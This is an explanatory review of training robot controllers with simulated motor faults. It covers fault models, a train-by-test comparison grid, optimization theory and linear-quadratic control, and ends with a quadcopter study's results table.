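# Training robot controllers with and without motor faults: effects on normal and faulted performance

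## Motor faults, training conditions and the comparisons that matter

A robot controller is the program that turns what a robot senses into commands for its motors. For walking robots, drones and robot arms, it is now often a neural network trained by trial and error in a simulator. The simulated robot usually has no faults, but some researchers make its motors weaken, jam or lose power during training so that the controller already has experience with broken motors when one breaks in the field. This practice is called fault injection. It can change how the controller copes with damage, and it can also improve or worsen its control of a healthy robot. These two effects have to be measured separately.

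Motors weaken and fail in ordinary use. Unitree's four-legged Go2 robot shuts down when any one of its motors passes about 86 °C, according to *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (2026). In a stress test for *The Open Ant* (2026), researchers loaded a research robot until its joints stalled, and one knee motor reached its 72 °C limit and cut out after about half an hour. Gear failure and electrical trouble can also cause faults, according to *WINFlowNets* (2026). Motors can weaken without being damaged, too. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) notes that a motor's torque (twisting force) scales with battery voltage, so any drop in voltage lowers its maximum torque.

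### Policies, rewards and returns

The learned function inside such a controller is called a policy. It takes in measurements such as joint angles, body tilt and its own last command, and outputs one number per motor, typically fifty times a second on a walking robot. Each number can take any value within a range, so this is called continuous control. On a drone, the number might set the power of a rotor. On a legged robot, it is usually a target angle for a joint, and a simpler controller calculates the torque needed to reach it.

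Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a policy. The programmer does not write down how to walk. The programmer writes a reward, a formula that scores each moment of behaviour. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Saving the Limping*, rewarded a four-legged robot for moving forward at 0.5 metres per second and took points off for sideways motion, large accelerations, power consumption and collisions. The sum of the rewards over one attempt, or episode, is the return. Most researchers discount later rewards, so that the quantity the policy should maximize is

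J = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The training algorithm runs the policy with a little randomness in its commands, sees which commands led to higher returns than expected, and adjusts the network to make those commands likelier.

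The average in that formula is over the training distribution, which is the set of conditions the robot meets in training and how often each occurs. A condition that never occurs in training contributes nothing to J, so training doesn't push the policy to handle it well. The policy may still do so, but only by luck or because the condition resembles one it trained on.

### Simulation and domain randomization

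Trial and error is slow on real robots and breaks them, and simulators remove both problems. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, trace the growth in the scale of simulated training to about 2021, when the simulator Isaac Gym ran physics and learning on one graphics processor, a hundred to a thousand times faster than earlier set-ups. One group then taught thousands of simulated copies of a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and the learned controller worked on the real robot. Researchers studying faults can also disable a simulated motor without damaging hardware.

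No simulator matches reality exactly. Aljalbout and colleagues call this mismatch the reality gap and warn that a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors. A common remedy is domain randomization, which trains one policy across randomly varied physical parameters so that it works for a range of them. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomization, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomization, which varies physical properties such as mass and friction. He and Xu describe an early example of dynamics randomization in which researchers varied mass, friction, damping and time delay during training in simulation. A real robot arm could then push objects into place without further training.

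Fault injection is dynamics randomization in which the varied parameter is the health of a motor. Okamoto, Kera and Kawamoto (2021) treated it this way in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Curriculum Dynamics Randomization for Fault-Tolerant Robot Control*. At the start of each episode, they picked one leg of a simulated robot at random and drew a coefficient k for its output. They trained the policy to maximize the return averaged over k and everything else that varied.

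Motor faults are only partly like the unknowns that ordinary randomization handles. The floor, for example, has a definite friction that the engineer doesn't know, and the policy should work whatever it is. But the same robot will be healthy for most of its life and damaged for some of it. Its performance in the nominal condition, with every motor working as designed, should therefore be reported separately, not just as part of an average. Training with faults may reduce nominal performance, since Liu and colleagues note that too much randomization can produce an over-cautious policy or make training collapse.

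### Four ways to break a motor

In *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control*, a survey of 172 publications on road vehicles, Stolte (2021) found two general approaches to modeling a faulty motor. Some engineers multiply the command by an effectiveness factor, and others shrink the range of outputs that the motor can reach. Robot learning researchers have adopted both approaches.

**Scaled output.** The motor delivers a fixed fraction of whatever the policy asks for. If u is the command and u′ is what the motor executes, then

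u′ = k · u

where k, the fault coefficient, runs from 1 (healthy) to 0 (dead). Okamoto and colleagues used this model, and so did *WINFlowNets*, with torque cut to a quarter.

**Capped output.** The motor obeys normally up to a reduced ceiling and can go no higher. If M is the healthy maximum and c the fraction of it that remains, then

u′ = the smaller of u and c · M

and for a motor that can push in both directions the same limit applies on the negative side. Bernini, Bessa and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control*, modelled a power loss on one rotor of a small drone this way, with c between 0.8 and 1.

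Authors may describe either model as "a motor at 80%", but the two treat the same commands differently. With a healthy maximum of 1:

| Command | Executed, scaled (k = 0.8) | Executed, capped (c = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A scaled motor and a capped motor can both produce anything from 0 to 0.8, so the robot has the same physical ability in each case, but the motors respond differently to commands. Under scaling, every command produces too little output, but a policy can correct for this, for example by commanding 0.625 to get 0.5. Under a cap, commands up to 0.8 work normally, and higher commands still produce only 0.8, which the policy cannot correct. A policy trained only on healthy motors may therefore perform well under a mild cap without any special skill, provided the task seldom requires full power. Good results under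 a cap are therefore weak evidence about performance under scaling.

**Locked joint.** The joint jams and keeps only a small range of motion. Liu and colleagues took the joint's angle at the moment of failure and overwrote the simulator's limits so that the joint could move only slightly either side of it. Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *FT-WBC*, left the joint's limits alone and restricted the command:

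executed target angle = commanded angle, held between θ − 0.05 and θ + 0.05 radians

where θ is the centre of the permitted band, which extends about 3 degrees to each side. On a physical robot Liu and colleagues did both. They clipped commands in software, which works on any joint, and they also bolted a 3D-printed brace across the joint, which is closer to a real jam but fits only the exposed lower joint of each leg.

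In a **complete power loss**, the motor produces no torque and the joint swings freely. Liu and colleagues explain that this differs greatly from locking because a locked joint can still hold up the body, while a free-swinging one cannot.

A fault may be present from the first step of an episode, as in Okamoto and colleagues, or begin at a random moment, as in Liu and colleagues. A fault that begins mid-episode also tests whether the robot can switch to a new gait without falling.

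### Why k = 0 can mean two different faults

Setting k to zero looks like complete power loss. Whether it is depends on which number the k multiplies. The low-level controller on a legged robot usually behaves like a spring with a damper:

torque = P × (target angle − actual angle) − D × (joint speed)

Here P is the stiffness of the spring and D is the strength of the damping. One option is to multiply the torque by k. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) did this for a 68 kg quadruped. At k = 0, the torque is zero and the joint goes limp.

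The other option is to multiply the policy's command before it becomes a target angle, as Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, did for robots under position control:

target angle = default angle + s × k × command

with s a fixed scale. At k = 0 the command has no effect, but the spring is still there at full strength, and it pulls the joint toward its default pose. Suppose the stiffness is 300 newton-metres per radian and the robot's weight bends the joint 0.1 radian away from that pose. With a scaled target the motor pushes back with 30 newton-metres. With a scaled torque it pushes back with nothing.

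A k of zero on the target is therefore closer to a locked joint than to a dead motor. Two research groups could both write "k = 0, total failure" when the leg collapses in one study and stands in the other. The two faults also differ at intermediate values. At k = 0.5, scaling the torque halves the joint's stiffness, so it sags under load. Scaling the target leaves the stiffness normal, but the joint moves only half as far from the default pose as the policy commands.

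### The train-by-test grid

The effect of fault injection comes out of a comparison between two policies, one trained only in the nominal condition and one trained with faults. Each policy then takes two tests, which gives four results:

| | Tested nominal | Tested with faults |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained nominal** | A | B |
| **Trained with faults** | C | D |

If higher numbers are better, two differences matter:

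nominal cost = A − C

fault gain = D − B

The nominal drop is how much worse a policy performs on a healthy robot because its training included faults. The fault gain is how much better it performs on a faulty robot for the same reason. Suppose a policy trained without faults walks 10 metres on a healthy robot and 4 metres on one with a weak motor, while a policy trained with faults walks 9 metres and 7 metres. In this invented example, the nominal drop is 1 metre and the fault gain is 3 metres. Either figure can be negative. A negative nominal drop would mean that training with faults made the policy better on a healthy robot too.

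A − B measures how much a fault harms an unprepared policy, and C − D measures how much worse a prepared policy does when a motor fails. Neither measures the effect of the training. C − D will be positive for almost any controller because a damaged robot can do less.

"Trained with faults" also covers a wide range of training setups. In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026), the robot was healthy in 20% of the fault-randomized policy's training episodes. Zhong and colleagues injected faults into 95% of episodes, leaving 5% healthy. If no episodes are healthy, the healthy robot is off-distribution, meaning outside the training conditions. A poor score in cell C then reflects a lack of training on the healthy robot at least as much as any compromise between healthy and faulty operation.

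The grid should also have a column for held-out faults, which are used only in testing. These can differ from the training faults in joint (training on front legs, testing on back legs), severity, or type. Zhong and colleagues trained on weakened motors and tested on locked joints, which are a different type of fault. Without this column, a high score in cell D could mean that the policy has learned to work around damage in general, or only that it has learned to handle the faults it was trained on.

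### When a result counts as a trade-off

A study can show a trade-off only if it tests controllers trained with and without motor faults under both normal and faulted conditions. The results must show that training with faults lowers normal performance and improves performance under faults. If normal performance drops with no improvement under faults, the fault-trained policy is worse overall. A study that finds an improvement under faults but never tests healthy robots cannot show whether normal performance fell.

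Many studies report results only for robots with faults. Zhong and colleagues report that with the front-right thigh motor at k = 0.1, their system survived 93.4% of simulated trials, against 52.3% for Robo-Duet, an earlier controller with no provision for faults. Their tables include no trials with healthy motors, so they can't show whether training with faults worsens normal performance. The advantage over Robo-Duet also can't be attributed to fault training alone, because the system adds a fault detector, a module that adjusts the robot's posture and extra reward terms.

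In the cerebellar-inspired study, the policy trained with randomized faults did better on average across the randomized conditions, but under certain faults it did worse than a policy trained only on a healthy robot. The researchers connect this with the known tension between robustness and performance. In the grid's terms, however, this is a negative fault gain for those faults, and it is not evidence that the fault-trained policy performed worse on the healthy robot.

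In *Multi-Task Learning of Active Fault-Tolerant Controller for Leg Failures in Quadruped robots*, Hou, Tu and colleagues (2024) compared a "normal" policy, trained only with healthy legs, with a "mix" policy, trained with healthy, unpowered and locked legs. They counted how often each policy stayed upright through eight-second simulated runs in all three conditions. The mix policy survived less often than the normal policy with healthy legs and slightly more often with locked joints. With unpowered joints, it had learned almost nothing useful. Mixed training therefore reduced healthy performance in exchange for a smaller gain with locked joints and almost none with unpowered joints.

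The same four survival rates can have three different causes. The conditions may conflict, because the gait that suits a healthy robot may be bad for a damaged one, so no single gait is best for both. The policy may be unable to tell which condition it is in, but could do well in either if it knew. Or a policy that does well in every condition may exist, but the training algorithm did not find it. Hou and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of teaching one network two very different skills, which is plausible, but comparing survival rates cannot by itself rule out the other explanations.

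### Budgets, seeds and inputs

An experiment can help narrow down the causes, but it first needs equal training budgets, since a policy that trains for longer may perform better for that reason alone. Liu and colleagues gave each deployable policy they compared the same total number of simulation steps, dividing the steps between stages when a method needed two. The principle carries over from research on transfer learning (the reuse of experience from one setting in another), where He and Xu reserve the term "negative transfer" for a result worse than training on the target alone under the same target budget.

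Policies trained for the same number of steps can still differ in how much they train with healthy motors. If 5% of the fault-trained policy's episodes are healthy, the nominal-trained policy gets twenty times as much healthy training. The fault-trained policy could therefore perform worse with healthy motors because it has trained less with them, and the gap might shrink if its training continued. Learning curves can help test this explanation. If healthy performance levelled off well before training ended, undertraining is less likely to be the cause, although the policy could also have settled on a mediocre solution.

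Two reinforcement learning runs can produce noticeably different policies even if they differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, including the network's starting values. A thousand trials of one trained policy show precisely how good that policy is, but not whether the same training method would produce another like it. Okamoto and colleagues trained with five seeds and ran 100 trials for each, which measures variation both between seeds and between trials. If healthy performance varies by 10% from seed to seed, a 5% drop after training with faults means little.

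Published comparisons often omit this spread. He and Xu graded one main claim from each of 185 robot-learning papers. They found that 145 papers isolated the factor they credited with the improvement, but only 15 of those also reported the variation. He and Xu selected the papers by hand, so the proportions describe only their sample.

The policies must also have the same inputs. A fault-informed policy receives a measurement or estimate of which motors are impaired and how badly. If it beats a nominal-trained policy without that input, the faults in training, the extra information or both could explain the difference. Liu and colleagues separated the two by training one policy in the faulty environment with a flag naming the failed joint and another in the same environment without the flag. Memory is also an input, because a policy that receives its recent commands and the resulting movements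 can detect that a joint keeps falling short and infer part of what the flag would provide. A fault-informed policy can be added to the grid as a third row. If it matches the nominal-trained policy on a healthy robot, and an otherwise identical policy without the fault information does not, then the missing information accounts for the latter's worse performance on a healthy robot.

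## What theory predicts when one policy must serve several conditions

Suppose that a fraction w of the training episodes include a motor fault and the rest are healthy. Training then tries to maximize

J(π) = (1 − w) · N(π) + w · F(π)

where π is the policy, N(π) is its average return in the nominal condition and F(π) is its average return under the training faults. At w = 0 the policy trains only on a healthy robot, and at w = 1 it trains only on faulty ones. For an ideal training algorithm, one that always finds the best available policy, a short proof shows which way each return can move as w rises.

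### What exact optimization guarantees

Take two fault fractions, with w₁ smaller than w₂. Let π₁ be the best policy at w₁ and π₂ the best policy at w₂, and write

ΔN = N(π₂) − N(π₁)

ΔF = F(π₂) − F(π₁)

Because π₁ is best at w₁, switching to π₂ cannot raise the objective there. Because π₂ is best at w₂, the same switch cannot lower the objective there. In symbols,

(1 − w₁) · ΔN + w₁ · ΔF ≤ 0

(1 − w₂) · ΔN + w₂ · ΔF ≥ 0

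Multiply the first line by (1 − w₂) and the second by (1 − w₁), then subtract the first from the second. The ΔN terms cancel, which leaves

(w₂ − w₁) · ΔF ≥ 0

Since w₂ is larger than w₁, ΔF cannot be negative, so by the first line ΔN cannot be positive. Raising the share of faulty episodes therefore cannot lower the return under faults or raise the return on a healthy robot.

In the train-by-test grid, the nominal-trained policy has w = 0, so neither the nominal cost nor the fault gain can be negative. The second inequality also limits how large the nominal cost can be:

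nominal cost ≤ w / (1 − w) × fault gain

If optimization is perfect and half the training episodes are faulty, the loss in normal performance is at most equal to the gain in faulted performance. If 95% are faulty, as in the training by Zhong and colleagues, the loss can be up to 19 times the gain. A policy trained mostly on faults can therefore lose a lot of normal performance even with perfect optimization. But if some episodes were healthy, a loss in normal performance with no gain in faulted performance means that optimization was imperfect.

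### When the guarantee applies

The proof holds for any set of policies, including small networks and networks without memory, as long as both policies come from the same set, with the same inputs, memory and network size. If a network is too small to hold two gaits, the resulting loss in performance reflects a real conflict for that network, though a larger network might avoid it.

The test score must also be the return that the policy trained on. Researchers often train with a reward that has many terms and then report distance walked or survival. A policy can increase its return by saving energy even if it walks less far.

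The faults in testing must match those in training, in type and in proportion. F is an average, so a policy can improve on average while getting worse under one fault. The uneven results in the cerebellar-inspired study could therefore arise even with perfect training. Small mismatches can matter too. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which the best domain-randomized policy breaks a safety limit on the real system, even though every training simulator can be arbitrarily close to it.

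If all these conditions hold and fault training still lowers performance under faults without raising it on a healthy robot, the nominal-trained policy scores higher on the fault-trained policy's own objective, so the training algorithm failed to find a better policy. If fault training improves performance both with and without faults, the algorithm failed to find a better policy in the nominal run. An inherent trade-off cannot produce either result, although either can appear by chance when there are few seeds or trials. Results from a quadcopter and a simulated walking robot, both covered later, appear to violate the prediction, which points to imperfect training or a mismatch.

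### A one-step example

A motor has to move a cart from position 1 to position 0. The policy issues one command u, and the cart ends at 1 − ku, where k is 1 for a healthy motor and 0.5 for a weak one. The penalty is the square of the final position. The policy receives no information about which motor it is controlling.

A policy trained only on the healthy motor commands u = 1. The cart ends at 0 with the healthy motor and at 0.5 with the weak one, for penalties of 0 and 0.25. A fault specialist commands u = 2, which is perfect for the weak motor but sends the healthy one to −1. For a mixture with a fraction w of weak motors, calculus gives the command with the lowest average penalty:

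u = (1 − 0.5w) / (1 − 0.75w)

| Share of faulty episodes (w) | Best command (u) | Healthy penalty | Faulty penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 1.83 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

As the share of faulty episodes grows, the healthy penalty only rises and the faulty penalty only falls, as the proof requires. The trade-off between them changes a great deal. Raising the share from zero to 50% adds 0.04 to the healthy penalty and removes 0.09 from the faulty one, while raising it from 80% to 100% adds 0.75 to the healthy penalty and removes about 0.06 from the faulty one. In this example, keeping a fifth of the episodes healthy achieves three-quarters of the possible reduction in the faulty penalty, with a quarter of the largest healthy penalty.

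The command in the row with w = 2/3, u = 4/3, also minimizes the larger of the two conditions' penalties. Both penalties equal 1/9 at this command, and any other command makes one of them larger.

The conflict in the example disappears if the command can't exceed 1, because u = 1 is then best for both motors. Fault training therefore changes nothing. The damage still reduces what the cart can do, since the weak motor's penalty can't fall below 0.25.

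### What a second step reveals

Now let the policy act twice. After a first command of 1.2, the cart is at −0.2 if the motor is healthy and at 0.4 if it is weak. The policy can compare the distance moved with the command:

k = distance moved / command

This gives 1.2/1.2 = 1 for the healthy motor and 0.6/1.2 = 0.5 for the weak one. The policy then divides the current position by k to get the second command, −0.2 or 0.8, and the cart arrives at 0 in both cases.

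If only the final position counts, one policy is now perfect for both motors. If the position after each step counts, the first-step penalty of 0.04 or 0.16 remains, but it does not grow with the length of the task. A fault signal that gives k before the first command removes that penalty too, because the policy can then start with the correct command, 1 or 2. Most of the conflict in the one-step version therefore arose because k was unknown.

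The policy needs memory here only if the starting position varies. When every attempt starts at 1, a position of 0.4 after one step can only mean a weak motor, so the current position is enough to identify the fault. When the starts vary, a normal or weak motor could have brought the cart to 0.4, so the policy has to remember where the cart was and what it commanded.

Some conflict between conditions can remain on a real robot. Sensor noise makes the estimate of k less accurate, and a robot may fall before it has gathered enough evidence to respond. A fault can also begin in the middle of a stride. To survive that, a healthy robot may need a slower or wider gait beforehand, which would reduce its normal performance even if it could detect faults instantly.

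### Worst-case training and robust Markov decision processes

Average-case training needs a value for w, and an engineer may not know how often motors will fail. Worst-case training avoids choosing w by maximizing the lowest return across the conditions. Its mathematical framework is the robust Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of reaching each next state from the current state and action. In the robust version, the designer knows only that those probabilities lie within some set.

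The best policy can be very sensitive to errors in these probabilities, as Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) noted in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. In a shorter paper on the same work, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, they set up the problem as a game. The controller picks actions to minimize the total penalty, and an opponent called nature picks probabilities from the allowed set to maximize it. Their solution works through this equation:

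v(i) = min over a of [ c(i, a) + ν · max over p of Σ p(j) · v(j) ]

Here v(i) is the worst-case future penalty from state i, c(i, a) is the immediate penalty for action a, ν is the discount factor and p(j) is the probability of moving to state j. For each action, the algorithm finds the most harmful allowed probabilities, then chooses the action with the lowest total. With suitable uncertainty sets, this takes little more computation than solving the ordinary problem.

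The method is fast because it lets the worst-case probabilities change at every step. For a robot, that would mean a motor can be weak at one moment and healthy the next, whichever does more harm. A loose connector might behave somewhat like this, but a worn gearbox wouldn't. Nilim and El Ghaoui also defined a version in which the probabilities stay fixed, which fits lasting damage better, but they considered it hard to solve. Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the fixed problem is NP-hard in general even with two possible models, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

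Whether the fault persists also determines whether memory helps. Grand-Clément proves that when nature can choose again after seeing each state, some optimal policy uses only the current state. When nature's choice is fixed, earlier outcomes help predict later ones. In his example, one of two actions leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, and the system then returns to the start. The two possible models differ in which action leads to the state worth 1. The best policy without memory always picks at random, while a policy with memory can pick at random once and use the result to choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, his formulas give expected returns of about 24.9 without memory and 49.3 with it. A policy that knew the model from the start would get about 49.7.

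Worst-case training may give almost no weight to healthy performance, which is a drawback for robots that are healthy most of the time. A damaged robot can usually do less, so the worst condition will nearly always be a faulty one. The objective can even ignore improvements in one condition that don't reduce performance in another. Grand-Clément describes two policies with the best possible guaranteed return, 1. One returns 1 in both models, while the other returns 1 in one model and 2 in the other, but the worst-case objective ranks them equally. A designer can reduce the problem by measuring how far the policy falls short of each condition's specialist and minimizing the largest shortfall.

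### Passive and active fault tolerance

Control engineers have long distinguished between a single controller that tolerates faults and one that reacts to them. Jiang (2003), in *Fault-tolerant Control System Design and Analysis*, defined passive fault tolerance as a robust controller with a fixed structure, designed to account for faults in advance. Active fault tolerance includes explicit fault detection. In the active systems that Rotondo, Nejjari and Puig describe, a module detects the fault and the control loop then adjusts to limit the loss of performance.

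The constant command of 1.2 in the cart example is a passive design. It needs no detector, but its compromise gets worse as the number of faults grows. If a third motor with k = 0.25 is added and all three are equally likely, the best single command becomes 4/3 and the healthy cart's penalty rises from 0.04 to 0.11.

An active design would command 2 when the detector signals a fault and 1 otherwise. It incurs no penalty when the detector is right, but a false alarm sends the healthy cart to −1, for a penalty of 1, and a missed fault gives a penalty of 0.25. If healthy and weak motors are equally common and the detector has error rate e on each, the average penalty is 0.625e. The passive command has an average penalty of 0.10, so the active design is better only if the detector is wrong less than 16% of the time. A policy trained with the detector's real error rate could do better than both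 by moving only part of the way toward 1 or 2.

A fault-informed policy is the learned counterpart of an active controller. A policy with memory comes close to an active controller without needing a separate fault detector. A memoryless policy trained with faults most closely matches passive control.

### What theorems on domain randomization assume

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, work out how much performance a policy can lose by training across many simulators. In their model, each episode runs in one of M simulators, chosen at random, and the policy isn't told which. They assume that training finds the policy with the best average return, that this policy can use its whole history, and that one of the M simulators matches the real robot. They compare this policy with a specialist for the real robot over an episode of H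 steps.

When the simulators are different enough for the policy to tell them apart, the total loss grows only as a power of the logarithm of H. When some are nearly identical, it grows roughly as the square root of H, and Chen and colleagues prove that no policy can avoid that growth in general. Either way, the loss per step falls as episodes get longer. With √H growth, it falls as 1/√H, so an episode 100 times longer has a tenth of the loss per step. Chen and colleagues note that a policy without memory can't achieve this in the worst case, because it can't identify its simulator.

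Their proof compares the policy with the best average return to a hand-designed policy that first runs tests to identify the simulator and then acts as its specialist, losing at most C in any simulator. The policy with the best average return can't have a larger average loss than the hand-designed one, so its total loss across all M simulators is at most M × C, and so is its loss in any single one. The same reasoning applies to unequal mixtures. If healthy episodes make up 5% of training, the loss on a healthy robot is at most 20 × C. The actual loss may be much smaller.

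The theorem also requires that the robot can get from any state to any other in a limited average time. For a legged robot, that includes getting up after a fall. Chen and colleagues show that without this condition, the loss can grow in proportion to H, because one early mistake may ruin the rest of the episode. Their main bounds also assume a finite number of states, but a robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously.

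The bounds are too loose to predict how much fault-free performance a particular robot would lose. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) criticizes them for growing with roughly the cube of the number of simulators. A robot with 12 motors and ten fault levels for each has 121 conditions, counting the healthy one, and 121 cubed is about 1.8 million. The theorem is useful for identifying what has to be true for one policy to perform nearly as well as every specialist.

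### Linear-quadratic control

Researchers have obtained more detailed results for the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem in control theory. The state x changes according to

next x = A · x + B · u + noise

and the penalty is quadratic in the state and the command. A and B are matrices, or single numbers in the simplest cases. A motor that delivers a fraction k of its command multiplies its part of B by k. The usual controller is memoryless and multiplies the state by a fixed gain.

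Sometimes no single gain stabilizes the system in every condition. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, with B = 1 and A equal to either 1.1 or −1.1. Without control, any error grows by 10% per step. A gain K stabilizes the system only if A + K lies between −1 and 1, so K must be negative when A is 1.1 and positive when A is −1.1. This conflict is limited to memoryless linear controllers. Setting the command to −0.21 times the previous state stabilizes both cases, and the error eventually shrinks by about 15% per step.

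Fujinami and colleagues found a similar benefit in a harder simulated problem, with ten inverted pendulums whose masses and lengths could differ by up to a factor of ten. Their algorithm lengthened the controller's memory whenever progress stalled. The penalty began to fall substantially only when the controller used the current state and the previous four.

A linear controller with memory isn't always enough. If A = 1 and B is either 1.1 or −1.1, the same command may push the system in either direction, and Fujinami and colleagues report that no linear controller can stabilize both versions. A nonlinear policy could make a small test push, observe which way the system moves and choose the right sign. Neural networks are nonlinear, so this limit doesn't apply to them directly. Ordinary motor weakening is easier to handle because k stays positive. In the cart example, any positive gain below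 2 eventually brings the cart to 0 with either motor.

Even when a good shared controller exists, training may not find it. Policy gradient methods repeatedly adjust a controller in the direction that most improves its score. For a single LQR system, they are guaranteed to reach the best controller from any stabilizing start, given suitable step sizes. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, explain that the proof of this doesn't extend to an average over two or more systems. They restored the guarantee by requiring the systems to be very similar. In their standardized units, the A and B matrices can differ by at most 1/500,000, and usually by less. Halving the strength of a motor with B = 1 changes B by 0.5, which is at least 250,000 times the limit.

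That condition is sufficient for the proof, but nobody has shown that training fails when it isn't met. Later work keeps the same kind of restriction. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) requires differences of at most 1/50,000. The algorithm in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) keeps every sampled system stable while the average penalty falls. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie assume that one gain can stabilize all the systems. Without a further assumption about the shape of the objective, they prove only that the algorithm approaches points where the slope is zero, which may not give the best controller.

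Other work measures how far a shared controller falls short of each specialist. *Multitask LQG Control* (2026), which also allows for noisy and incomplete measurements, bounds this loss for each task and concludes that differences between tasks limit any common controller. The loss can still be small. In *Policy Gradient Bounds in Multitask LQR*, Stamouli, Toso and colleagues (2025) trained one controller for six simulated pendulums with different masses, lengths and penalty weights. Its penalty ended within 0.15 of each specialist's, although an older measure of how much the tasks differed came to 2.3 million. A pessimistic bound is therefore poor evidence of a serious trade-off.

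Averaging and worst-case design also respond differently to new data. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, considered an engineer who estimates an unknown system from experiments and then randomizes over the remaining uncertainty. As data accumulate, domain randomization approaches the best controller at the fastest possible rate, up to a constant factor. Their bound for worst-case design is looser in the long run but applies after fewer experiments in many systems. Fault injection differs from this setting because more measurements of a healthy robot narrow the uncertainty about its friction or mass but don't rule out a later motor failure, so the range of faults in training doesn't shrink to a single case.

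Most of the assumptions behind these proofs don't hold for neural-network training. The LQR analyses use linear controllers and calculate gradients from known equations, while a robot's training algorithm has to estimate gradients from a limited number of noisy episodes. The same network weights also serve every condition, so an update that helps with a dead motor can disturb a healthy gait. Chen and colleagues avoid these difficulties by assuming a perfect optimizer. The theory can therefore show that perfect training would never produce a particular outcome, but it can't predict how often real training will produce it.

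## A quadcopter trained with and without motor power loss

In 2021, researchers from Uber and the École Polytechnique in France trained small neural networks to steer a simulated quadcopter. Some networks trained only with healthy motors, and others trained with one motor that could lose power. The researchers tested both kinds with and without the power loss, making this an early study to cover all four combinations of training and testing conditions. Under faults, the fault-trained network did slightly worse than a network trained only with healthy motors. On a healthy quadcopter, it did slightly worse on two of three measures.

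Bernini, Bessa and colleagues (2021), in *A Few Lessons Learned in Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Attitude Control*, called this result non-intuitive and left the explanation to later work. Bernini and colleagues returned to it in their paper on formal performance metrics.

### The drone, the task and the fault

The Crazyflie 2.0 is a palm-sized research drone that turns by running its four rotors at different speeds. To pitch, it speeds up one pair of neighbouring rotors relative to the other pair. To yaw, or turn about its vertical axis, it speeds up the two rotors that spin one way relative to the two that spin the other way. Every kind of turn uses all four rotors, so one weak rotor can disturb any turn.

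The networks controlled how fast the drone rotated, while a conventional controller held its altitude. Every 0.03 seconds, the network issued new commands to bring the roll, pitch and yaw rates closer to their targets. In each one-second training episode, the target was a constant rate of up to 0.6 radians per second (about 34 degrees per second) in either direction, then zero. The reward was the negative of the distance between the actual and target rates, so a network scored best by reaching the target quickly and staying there.

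Bernini and colleagues created the fault by capping motor 1 at between 80% and 100% of its maximum command, and fault training covered this whole range. They also gave the network the size of the cap as an input, arguing that a real drone could detect such a failure almost immediately. In testing, a fault could begin whenever the target changed.

A drone can partly compensate for this fault, so a controller can learn something useful from training with it. Bernini and colleagues note that the drone can recover some control if its other three motors are held to the same limit as the weak one, provided the loss is mild and the target isn't too demanding.

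### Scores in all four cells

The researchers compared four learning algorithms. DDPG, TD3 and SAC reuse experience stored from earlier in training, while PPO learns only from its latest attempts. For the healthy drone, the researchers combined these algorithms with 20 network shapes and three sets of inputs, which made 240 combinations. They trained each combination for three million steps and saved the network at 30 points during training. Each of the 7,200 saved networks then flew 100 test episodes of 20 seconds. SAC and DDPG produced the best networks.

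To score the flights, Bernini and colleagues wrote their requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a quantity changes over time. A program could then check every change of target automatically. Suppose the target jumps from 0 to 0.2 radians per second:

- The drone passes on rise time if it gets within 5% of the target, which here means reaching 0.19, in half a second.
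- It passes on overshoot if it exceeds the target by less than 10% of the jump during the first quarter of a second, which means staying below 0.22.
- It passes on offset if it stays within 5% of the jump during the next quarter of a second, between 0.19 and 0.21.

The table gives the percentage of target changes that passed each test, for the best SAC networks and for two conventional controllers.

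| Controller | Tested | Rise time | Offset | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, trained nominal | nominal | 97.35 | 99.54 | 96.55 |
| SAC, trained nominal | with faults | 94.20 | 81.58 | 92.85 |
| SAC, trained with faults | nominal | 95.35 | 95.42 | 97.47 |
| SAC, trained with faults | with faults | 90.93 | 79.00 | 90.45 |
| PID1 | nominal | 7.73 | 3.44 | 94.88 |
| PID1 | with faults | 14.50 | 3.71 | 92.13 |
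| PID2 | nominal | 70.52 | 0.52 | 100.00 |
| PID2 | with faults | 58.24 | 2.94 | 93.98 |

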